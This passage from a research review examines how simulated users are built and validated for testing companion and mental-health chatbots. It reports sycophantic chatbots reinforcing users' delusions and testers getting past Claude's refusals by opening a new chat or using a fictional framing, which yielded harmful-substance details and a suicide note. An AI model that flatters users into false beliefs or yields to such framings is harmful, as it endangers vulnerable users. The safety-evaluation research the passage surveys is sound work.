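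*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested whether reminders help. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played students with moderate or severe ADHD who were telling a friend about their day at school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 ADHD symptoms, without seeing the persona card, for a total score from 0 to 54.

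The reminders varied in content and timing. Some repeated the whole persona card, while others were two general sentences telling the model to remember its persona. Some conversations had reminders after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages, and others had one whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. In the last version, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote instructions about the symptoms that had changed. The final column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the eighth message.

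| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole persona card | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona card | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instructions about specific symptoms | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

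Without reminders, most of the visible symptoms had disappeared by the end. Repeating the card worked somewhat better than the general sentences. Waiting for signs of drift had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it saved no effort because the score moved so often that these conversations usually had more than three reminders.

The 87% covers only the decline after the eighth message. Roughly 8 of the 20 points lost without reminders had already been lost by then, before any reminder could take effect. The specific instructions also told the model which of the 18 symptoms to show more or less of, and the same judges then scored it on those 18 symptoms, so some of the improvement may come from coaching the model on what would be scored.

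It is also unclear how much of the decline is unrealistic. The study had no real students for comparison, and someone who has just told a friend about losing their homework may well go on to talk about something else. Simulated patients who mention every symptom are already a problem, and a reminder could make a simulated user more faithful to the card but less like a person. Leins and colleagues aimed to make each simulated student behave as it had in the first four messages. That is reasonable for ADHD, which doesn't change in half an hour, but a companion user's attachment is supposed to change.

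If role loss explains the gap, the gap should widen as a conversation gets longer. It should be larger in companion sessions, which can go on for months, than in a short exchange about a flight, but it should also appear in long coding sessions. No one has tested whether emotional conversations make role loss worse. Lu and colleagues found that emotional messages moved chatbots away from the assistant character, so such messages might help a simulator avoid slipping back into it.

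### Conversations that nobody can study

Researchers who want to train a simulator on real users mostly rely on two public collections. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. Zheng and colleagues gathered LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023 from a website where anyone could talk to 25 models for free, on terms that allowed publication. People who want to tell a chatbot a secret have good reason to avoid both services.

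LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations, averaging two exchanges each. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 33,968 of them for sexual content and 863 for self-harm. The real numbers are probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found that the tool missed many harmful messages. But the flagged conversations may not be intimate. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the collection as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. A conversation in which someone tests whether a model will write a sex scene is a poor example for simulating a user who has been writing one with the same character for a month.

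Filtering then removes much of the little data there is. Zheng and colleagues labeled unsafe conversations but kept them so that others could study them. They did try to remove conversations containing information that could identify someone, which people are probably more likely to include when they write about their families. Researchers who use these collections often filter them again, as Liu and colleagues and Gul and colleagues did with WildChat, and so lose conversations needed to simulate distressed users.

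Newer collections solve some of these problems. *sharetrawl*, last updated in September 2026, contains 244,484 conversations, including toxic ones, from nine platforms. According to its description, public collections lag 6 to 12 months behind current use. But sharetrawl contains conversations that people chose to share publicly, so it is likely to miss the most private ones. *WildChat 4.8M Full* includes technical details about users' browsers that can help researchers link one person's conversations, which would be useful for studying returning users.

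This explanation applies most to emotional, companion and role-play sessions. If it is right, simulators should improve when they have suitable examples, as Meshi and colleagues' simulated shoppers did. This is untested for conversations about grief.

### What simulators learn from real users

Chatbots are usually trained to write the assistant's messages, but UserLM is trained to write the user's. Naous and colleagues took 343,951 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what each user wanted. They then trained a base model on the summaries and conversations. A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples. The model is trained to write the first message from the summary alone, the second and third from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a signal that the user has left.

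This makes the simulated user behave much less like an assistant. UserLM's opening messages were as varied in their wording as real users'. It was also much better at ending conversations where the real user had, scoring 64 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes leaving too early or too late, while none of the assistants scored above 15. GPT-4o completed 57.4% of math and coding tasks when UserLM played the user and 74.6% when another GPT-4o did.

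That drop doesn't prove that UserLM gives the more accurate result, because the experiment had no real users. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for the two GPT simulators, and often added its own requirements. Real users also leave out information and add requirements, but perhaps not as often.

UserLM is less suitable for companion sessions. It was trained on stretches of at most 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, so its training never covered how someone behaves after hundreds of messages. Its prompt includes a summary of what the user wants, but Marian may not want anything in particular. Liu and colleagues also applied restrictions that UserLM's developers recommend to prevent mistakes. UserLM had to rewrite any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, and it couldn't begin a message with "I", "You" or "Here". Marian could not have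 answered "ok", and she would probably have had to rephrase "you're easier to talk to than my daughter tbh".

A model can also learn to sound like a user without learning to react like one. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLM* that models trained to reproduce people's exact words picked up their tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. Their HumanLM model first uses a text, and usually a profile of the person responding to it, to describe that person's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance or way of communicating. During training, a judge compares these descriptions with what the person wrote and rewards the ones that fit. The model also learns to turn the descriptions into a reply. For example, it might infer that someone pities wildfire victims and is angry with the government, and then write a sarcastic comment that expresses both.

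HumanLM scored 13.2 out of 100 for matching the main points of real responses, on average 16.3% better than the best alternatives. Its advantage was smallest in conversations with chatbots, where it scored 6.08, the best alternative 5.83 and UserLM 2.47. This may be because those conversations, which came from WildChat, had no user profiles. In a separate test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post about somebody's personal problem and compared it with replies from three models. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, and the next best model's in 30.6%.

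HumanLM can learn only the states of mind that a judge can infer from the text. In the shopping conversations, neither human readers nor a language model could infer much about how frustrated people had felt. If a user hid their despair and asked about soup, HumanLM would learn only to produce the question. To learn more, it would need conversations in which users also reported how they felt.

Artificial conversations are no substitute for real ones in training a user simulator. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, trained one model on 10,000 responses written by a language model and another on about 10,000 written by people. The first steadily improved at matching its examples, while the second hardly improved. Qwen3-8B could predict text from GPT-4o-mini nearly as well as its own, but people's responses were much more varied and harder to predict.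 When responding to a post asking whether social media and politics ruin people's lives, the language model agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while real people also mocked the question. A simulator trained on invented companion chats could therefore seem to improve a great deal without becoming any more like a real user of companion chatbots.

### A user whom the chatbot changes

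Even a perfect record of how Marian wrote in March might not show how she would write in June, because by then the chatbot may have changed what she believes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show how this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. "Bayesian" means that the user follows the rules of probability when revising a belief. In their model, the user is unsure whether a claim is true, and each round of conversation has four steps:

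1. The user voices an opinion. If she thinks the claim is 20% likely, she speaks in favor of it 20% of the time and against it 80% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up a few facts that bear on the claim.
3. The chatbot decides what to tell her. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
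4. The user revises her belief as if the chatbot were impartial, and her new belief determines what she is likely to say next.

The size of each revision depends on how much more likely she thinks the reply would be if the claim were true:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if the claim is true) ÷ P(reply if it is false)

Chandra and colleagues set the two probabilities at 3/5 and 2/5, so each supportive reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. Suppose Marian has asked the chatbot to answer as her husband would have, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that he is really speaking to her. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. She mentions the idea and the chatbot supports it, which raises the odds to 0.375 and her belief to 27%. She is now more likely to mention it again, and so to hear more support. The last column shows her chance of eventually becoming convinced if the chatbot flatters her every time and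 the conversation has no time limit.

| Supportive replies in a row | Odds | Her belief, and her chance of voicing it next | Chance of becoming convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% | 65% |

Most users like Marian would not be harmed by this. If Marian starts by saying that it's only a computer, the chatbot agrees with that instead, and her belief falls to 14%. The chatbot therefore leads a few users into a delusion and the rest away from it, depending largely on what they happen to say early on.

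Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, with users who started out 50% sure of a false answer. Almost none became 99% sure of it when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it always flattered them. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than one that flattered them equally often. So the harm came partly from the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies reinforcing each other, and not just from the falsehoods.

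Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose facts that suited the user. A judge that checked only the accuracy of each reply would miss this selection. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them were also safer. Delusions among these users became less common once the chatbot flattered them more than about 60% of the time, because they noticed and stopped trusting it. A realistic simulated user would therefore need to be able to grow suspicious of the chatbot as well as be convinced by it.

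On its own, a persona card that put Marian's belief at 20% would have her mention the idea about as often in the third week as in the first. A simulated user also reads the conversation, so its behavior can change even if the card doesn't, but the changes don't resemble people's. The twins in Kirk and colleagues' study did not become friendlier when the chatbot did, and GPT-6 Luna in Huang's experiment reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right.

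The model shows that such a loop is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The best evidence from real people is Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the 19 harmed users, which could not prove cause and effect. The model also covers only belief in a single claim. Attachment may grow in a similar way. The romantic exchanges in Moore and colleagues' logs fit that idea, but it is untested.

If the loop is real, the gap between simulated and real users should widen over time, especially with chatbots that flatter. It should also matter much more in companion sessions and conversations involving delusions than in booking a flight, where the customer may lose patience but their beliefs don't usually change.

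Better software can give a simulated user beliefs and attachments that change, as Shen and colleagues did in their 30-day simulations, but testers still need to know how large the changes should be. Chandra and colleagues chose their probabilities arbitrarily. That choice doesn't affect the overall pattern much, but it does affect how quickly a user becomes convinced. If each supportive reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, Marian needs 15 in a row to go from 20% to 99% sure that her husband is speaking to her. If it multiplies them by 1.1, she needs 63. A test with 30 exchanges could capture the whole of the first spiral but would end long before the second was complete. To find out which multiplier is more realistic, researchers would have to ask real people repeatedly what they believe and how attached they feel over the weeks that they talk to a chatbot.

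## Tests built on real conversations, human actors and real data

Asking people the same questions for weeks is slow. In the meantime, testers can replay messages from real users, have a person play the user, or train the simulator on data from people who were looking for help. A replay preserves the user's words but can't show how the user would react to a new reply. An actor can react but isn't really in trouble. A trained simulator may write more like a distressed person, but its reactions are still a model's predictions.

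### Replaying recorded conversations

In December 2025 Anthropic described how it tests whether Claude can recover when a conversation about suicide or self-harm has gone wrong. It takes real conversations people had with older Claude models, stops them partway and has a newer model continue. The newer model reads the older model's replies as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so one that would have answered well at the start may continue in the wrong direction.

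The table shows how often three models responded appropriately in this test and in two others, one using single messages that clearly indicated risk and one using simulated conversations.

| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

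The models score almost the same on single messages. The other two tests rank them in the same order, but the gap between best and worst is 30 points with simulated users and 55 points in the replays.

Opus 4.5 scored higher in the replays, which Anthropic calls the harder test, but the two percentages can't be compared directly. A replay tests whether a model can change direction at one point, whereas a simulated conversation gives it many chances to fail. A model with a 98.5% chance of getting each reply right would get all ten right in only 86% of ten-reply conversations. The replay score also doesn't show how often Opus 4.5 would get into such a situation by itself.

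The choice of conversations affects the scores too. Suppose two models each mishandle one conversation in ten, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester replays only the conversations that the first model mishandled, the second will handle about 90% of them well and look far safer, although the two are equally safe. Anthropic's recordings came from older models that had sometimes responded badly. If some came from Opus 4.1, this could explain part of its low score.

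The two methods give very different impressions of sycophancy. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when they continued older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It thinks Haiku did best because its training emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive.

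Replays closely match one real situation, in which a company replaces the model behind a companion app and the new model continues conversations that the old one began.

The main limit of recorded conversations is that the user can't respond to a better reply. Suppose Marian told an older model that it was easier to talk to than her daughter, the model agreed, and she wrote "then i wont bother her". If a newer model asks about the daughter instead, Marian's recorded answer no longer makes sense. The tester can score the new reply and stop there, or have a simulator write what Marian says next, which brings back all the problems of simulated users. For role-play, the tester also needs more than the saved transcript, which leaves out the replies the user rejected. Joel may have deleted two replies before accepting a third.

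### Company tests since then

Anthropic's newer mental health results come from simulated users. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report Anthropic published with the model, gives scores for single messages and simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, but none for replays. Anthropic's experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of the simulated conversations when testers connected to it directly, and throughout 94% when it had the standing instructions it receives on Claude's website.

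Those instructions made more difference than any change of model in the same test. The December 2025 tests left them out, so the replay scores describe the models, not what people on the website would have experienced. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the 54% of an earlier model, Mythos 5. The gap between the 60% and Opus 4.5's earlier 86% doesn't show that Claude has become worse, because Anthropic regularly changes its tests. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had mental health results similar to Opus 5's, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

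OpenAI also tests its models on real traffic. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives "Production Benchmarks" scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926 (higher is better). OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so 0.273 doesn't mean that the August version mishandled nearly three quarters of real conversations about mental health. OpenAI was still using this kind of test in September 2026, when its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described that model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from production and from people trying to provoke failures.

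Even a company with access to all of its chatbot's conversations may have trouble finding the ones it needs for a test. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. Suppose 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal intent, and a detector finds all of them but also flags 0.1% of the others. Two in five flagged conversations would be false alarms, and a replay test built from the flagged conversations would partly measure how a model responds to people who aren't suicidal.

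### Counselors who played difficult users

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced counselors play people who were hard to help. The study covered eight Chinese chatbots, seven built for emotional support and one general assistant, Doubao. Each counselor talked to three of them without knowing which they were, and could end each conversation at any point, up to 100 turns. The counselors rated the chatbots on ten standard scales and then gave a 45-minute interview.

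Yang and colleagues identified six kinds of difficult behavior. The counselors hinted at danger, gave minimal or vague answers, rejected help, avoided the central problem, showed unstable or intense emotions, and interpreted things in rigid, negative ways. The chatbots often missed the hints, sometimes treating a sign of danger as a casual goodbye. A simulated user would probably have stated the danger outright, so this failure could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary simulation.

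The standard scales cover qualities such as empathy, consistency and safety. In the interviews, the counselors described four abilities that these scales don't fully capture:

- recognizing feelings that the user only implies
- exploring the problem before giving advice
- supporting the user without taking their side on everything
- responding to the user's own situation instead of using stock phrases

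A chatbot that tells Marian her daughter sounds selfish might score well for empathy, even though it has heard only Marian's side and has made reconciliation less likely.

Yang and colleagues then built a simulated user with five of the six behaviors, leaving out signs of danger because of the models' safety controls. The table compares the eight chatbots' average scores, out of 5, in the two parts of the study. The counselors rated their own conversations, and a language model, Qwen3-Max, rated the simulated ones.

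| Scale | Counselors as users | Simulated difficult users |
|---|---|---|
| Mood improvement | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Engagement | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Empathy | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Safety | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Consistency | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The simulated users seem to have been much harder to comfort than the people the counselors played. The judge may partly explain this difference, since Yang and colleagues found that it gave every system very low scores for mood improvement.

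The simulator's design probably also contributed to the low scores. Before each user message, a language model updates the user's emotional state, taking the chatbot's last reply into account. But 30% of the time, the program forces that state to get worse, whatever the chatbot wrote, so even an excellent listener would have trouble improving the user's mood. When Yang and colleagues added the difficult behaviors to an ordinary simulated user one at a time, unstable emotions cut one chatbot's score for mood improvement from 3.24 to 1.10, while limited disclosure cut it only to 2.92. The low scores may therefore reflect the forced bad moods more than the reticence of real users.

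Counselors can draw on clients they have met, and *The Average Patient*, in which students faked an injury, suggests that people can imitate patients better than language models do. But the counselors weren't in distress, and they were imitating people who had sought counseling, which most companion users haven't done. Eight counselors with three conversations each can reveal behaviors and failures that testers hadn't thought of, but not how common they are.

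### Testers who posed as teenagers

Human testers can also use the whole product as a customer would. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, set up Claude accounts for invented users aged 13 to 17 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but users state their own age. In January and February 2026, the testers used Claude on the website and in the app, with free and paid accounts, and with memory on and off.

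Within a single conversation, Claude handled crises well, offering a crisis line and holding firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But after disclosing suicidal thoughts in one chat, testers could open another and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had refused to give in the first, even with memory on. A test that starts every conversation from scratch can't find this failure, because the warning signs are in an earlier chat.

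Fiction also weakened Claude's safeguards. Claude wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester asked for one as part of a story. Anthropic also mentions in the Fable 5.1 system card that Opus 5 was susceptible to fictional and role-play framings. Transluce, a research organization, found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. These findings don't settle what a chatbot should do with Joel's story, because a request for a suicide note is a much clearer case than a radio operator who switches off his beacon.

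Common Sense Media gives examples rather than failure rates. Its testers were pretending to be teenagers, so they may have asked what an adult expects a troubled teenager to ask. But the failure doesn't depend on how well the testers acted, because a real teenager could open a new chat just as easily.

### Simulators trained on people seeking support

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) trained a simulated user on 8,868 Reddit conversations in which someone described a problem and others replied. They gave each person a profile with a summary of the problem and nine features, such as how much the person resists advice, how much they disclose, how long their messages are and whether they swear.

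They first trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict the person's next message from the profile and the conversation so far. Then they added four small sets of extra weights, called experts, to its layers. For a layer with input x, the output is:

y = Wx + α₁Δ₁(x) + α₂Δ₂(x) + α₃Δ₃(x) + α₄Δ₄(x)

W is the layer's ordinary weights, which no longer change, and each Δ is one expert's contribution. The shares, α, add up to 1 and depend on the profile, so a withdrawn user gets a different mixture from a talkative one. The mixture stays the same throughout the conversation, whereas a persona card may lose influence as the text after it grows.

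The simulator followed its profiles better than general assistants did, but not closely. Heo and colleagues labeled its messages and compared the labels with the profiles. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulator scored 0.55, GPT-5 scored 0.32 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.43. The simulator's scores were lower for disclosure (0.45) and resistance (0.43), two of the features that matter most in a test of emotional support.

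Its users were also more varied than those of four earlier simulators. The average cosine distance between two users' messages was 0.74, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for the other simulators. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, its users averaged −0.06, while the other simulators' users averaged between 0.61 and 0.96, which is unusually positive for people seeking emotional support.

Heo and colleagues compare their simulated users only with those from other simulators. Random noise can also add variety, as in *The Average Patient*, so they would need to compare their users with the original Reddit posters to show that the extra variety is realistic.

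The ratings of realism have the same limit. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of conversations and judged how natural the user sounded, how well it stayed in the role of someone seeking help, and how believable its emotions were. The new simulator won 69.5% of comparisons with three earlier ones, lost 17% and tied the rest. Two of the students agreed on 74% to 81% of pairs, depending on the criterion, but the third agreed with either of them on only 30% to 43%. The win rate may therefore mostly reflect the preferences of two people. The students also only compared simulations with each other, so the results don't show whether any of them would pass for a real person.

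The evidence that this simulator makes a harder test is stronger. Chatbots gave its simulated users less useful suggestions and information than they gave those of an older simulator, ESC-Judge. Two psychology students who read 60 of the conversations found a larger drop in usefulness than the model judge did. The chatbots kept apologizing to resistant users and kept asking questions of users who said little.

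The training data still differ from companion chats because Reddit users write publicly to strangers and get replies from people, not chatbots. Heo and colleagues also removed emojis and posts with few upvotes. A simulator trained on this material may learn how people sound when they are upset, but not how they talk to a companion they have known for months.

Transluce made its simulated users more realistic without training on transcripts. It used anonymized insights from OpenAI and Anthropic into how people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. It then ran more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, with 77 model versions. This approach gives an outside organization some information that otherwise only the companies have, but other researchers can't check how closely the simulated users match the real ones.

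### Disclosure that depends on the chatbot

Real people decide what to reveal partly by how the listener responds. Heo and colleagues give each simulated user a fixed level of disclosure for the whole conversation, so the user can't open up more when the chatbot responds well. Yang and colleagues let the chatbot's last reply affect the user's emotions, but they also set the level of disclosure in advance. Of the simulators discussed so far, PatientAct, the therapy client with trust thresholds, comes closest to how real people disclose, but nobody has checked those thresholds against real clients.

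Researchers could estimate these effects from data they already have. Heo and colleagues labeled the level of disclosure in each Reddit message along with the reply that came before it, then averaged the labels for each person. The unaveraged labels could show which replies people open up to. If, hypothetically, real users revealed something new after 30% of open questions but only 10% of pieces of advice, a simulated user should show a similar difference. Real figures wouldn't prove that the questions caused the disclosure, since people who are ready to talk may also attract more questions, but they would be a better starting point than a designer's guess.

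### Privacy, consent and risk

The most realistic data are also the most private. Anthropic replays conversations that people shared anonymously through a feedback button. Someone who presses it to complain about a bad reply may not expect a conversation about suicide to become a test for later models. This method also overrepresents conversations that people felt strongly enough about to rate, and people ashamed of what they wrote are probably less likely to share it.

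Heo and colleagues masked personal details in the Reddit conversations, but a story can identify someone even without a name. A simulator might also repeat distinctive passages from its training data, so developers should check for this before releasing it. Other people's privacy is harder to protect. Marian can agree to donate her conversations, but many of them mention her daughter, who hasn't agreed.

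Live tests can expose people to new harm, unlike replays and simulators, which is why Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment in which a chatbot would reinforce real people's delusions. Using test accounts for invented teenagers meant that real ones didn't have to discuss suicide with a product that might respond badly. Actors still face some risk, since playing someone in despair for hours may upset them, and testers should let them stop at any time. People who have been suicidal or dependent on a companion chatbot could contribute more safely by reviewing finished transcripts than by acting out their own history.

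### A test plan for Marian

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its companion app is more likely than the current one to draw Marian away from her daughter. It could start by asking adult users to donate their conversations, explaining exactly how it will use them and letting people withdraw. It could then select 400 conversations in which the user compares the companion favorably with a friend or relative, and set half aside for replays.

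Each of the 200 replays stops just after the user's remark, and both versions write the next reply. Readers judge whether each reply discourages human contact, without knowing which version wrote it. If one version fails 20% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. The test would show how the two versions respond to real remarks of this kind, but not what the users would do next.

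Six counselors who have worked with bereaved people then play versions of Marian in the real app for three weeks, with its memory on. They skip days, start new chats and ignore some of the companion's messages. Each counselor uses both versions of the companion, and half start with the old one. The company would learn what kinds of failure can happen over time, including some that its scoring criteria don't yet cover, but six actors can't establish how often they happen.

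To test more conversations, the company builds two simulators from different language models and gives both the other 200 donated conversations as examples. It first tests the simulators on the replay set by stopping each conversation at several points and comparing the simulated next message with the real one. The simulated users should roughly match the real ones in how long their messages are, how much they reveal after similar replies, how quickly they become friendlier and how often they leave. If they don't, the company can use them to look for failures but not to estimate how often failures occur.

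If they do, each simulator holds 1,000 long conversations with each version. The company should trust a difference between the versions only if it appears with both simulators. If a version never fails in 1,000 conversations, its failure rate with those simulated users is probably below 0.3%. The rate with real users could still be higher, because checking one message at a time doesn't show that a simulator changes realistically over three weeks.

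None of these tests would show whether Marian sees her daughter less. If they reveal no serious failures, the company could invite adults who already use the app and aren't in crisis to join a study. It would randomly assign them to the old or new version and ask them every week how often they had seen or called family and friends. A clinician would review the answers and could move anyone back to the old version or end the study.

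If the new version does better in the replays but worse in the simulated conversations, the company should read the messages that came before the simulated failures. If the simulated Marians became devoted to the companion after two messages, while the donors took weeks, the simulator probably caused the failures. If they became attached at about the same pace as the donors, the new version may respond well when Marian compares it with her daughter but also make her more likely to prefer it to her daughter, and the company should delay the release.
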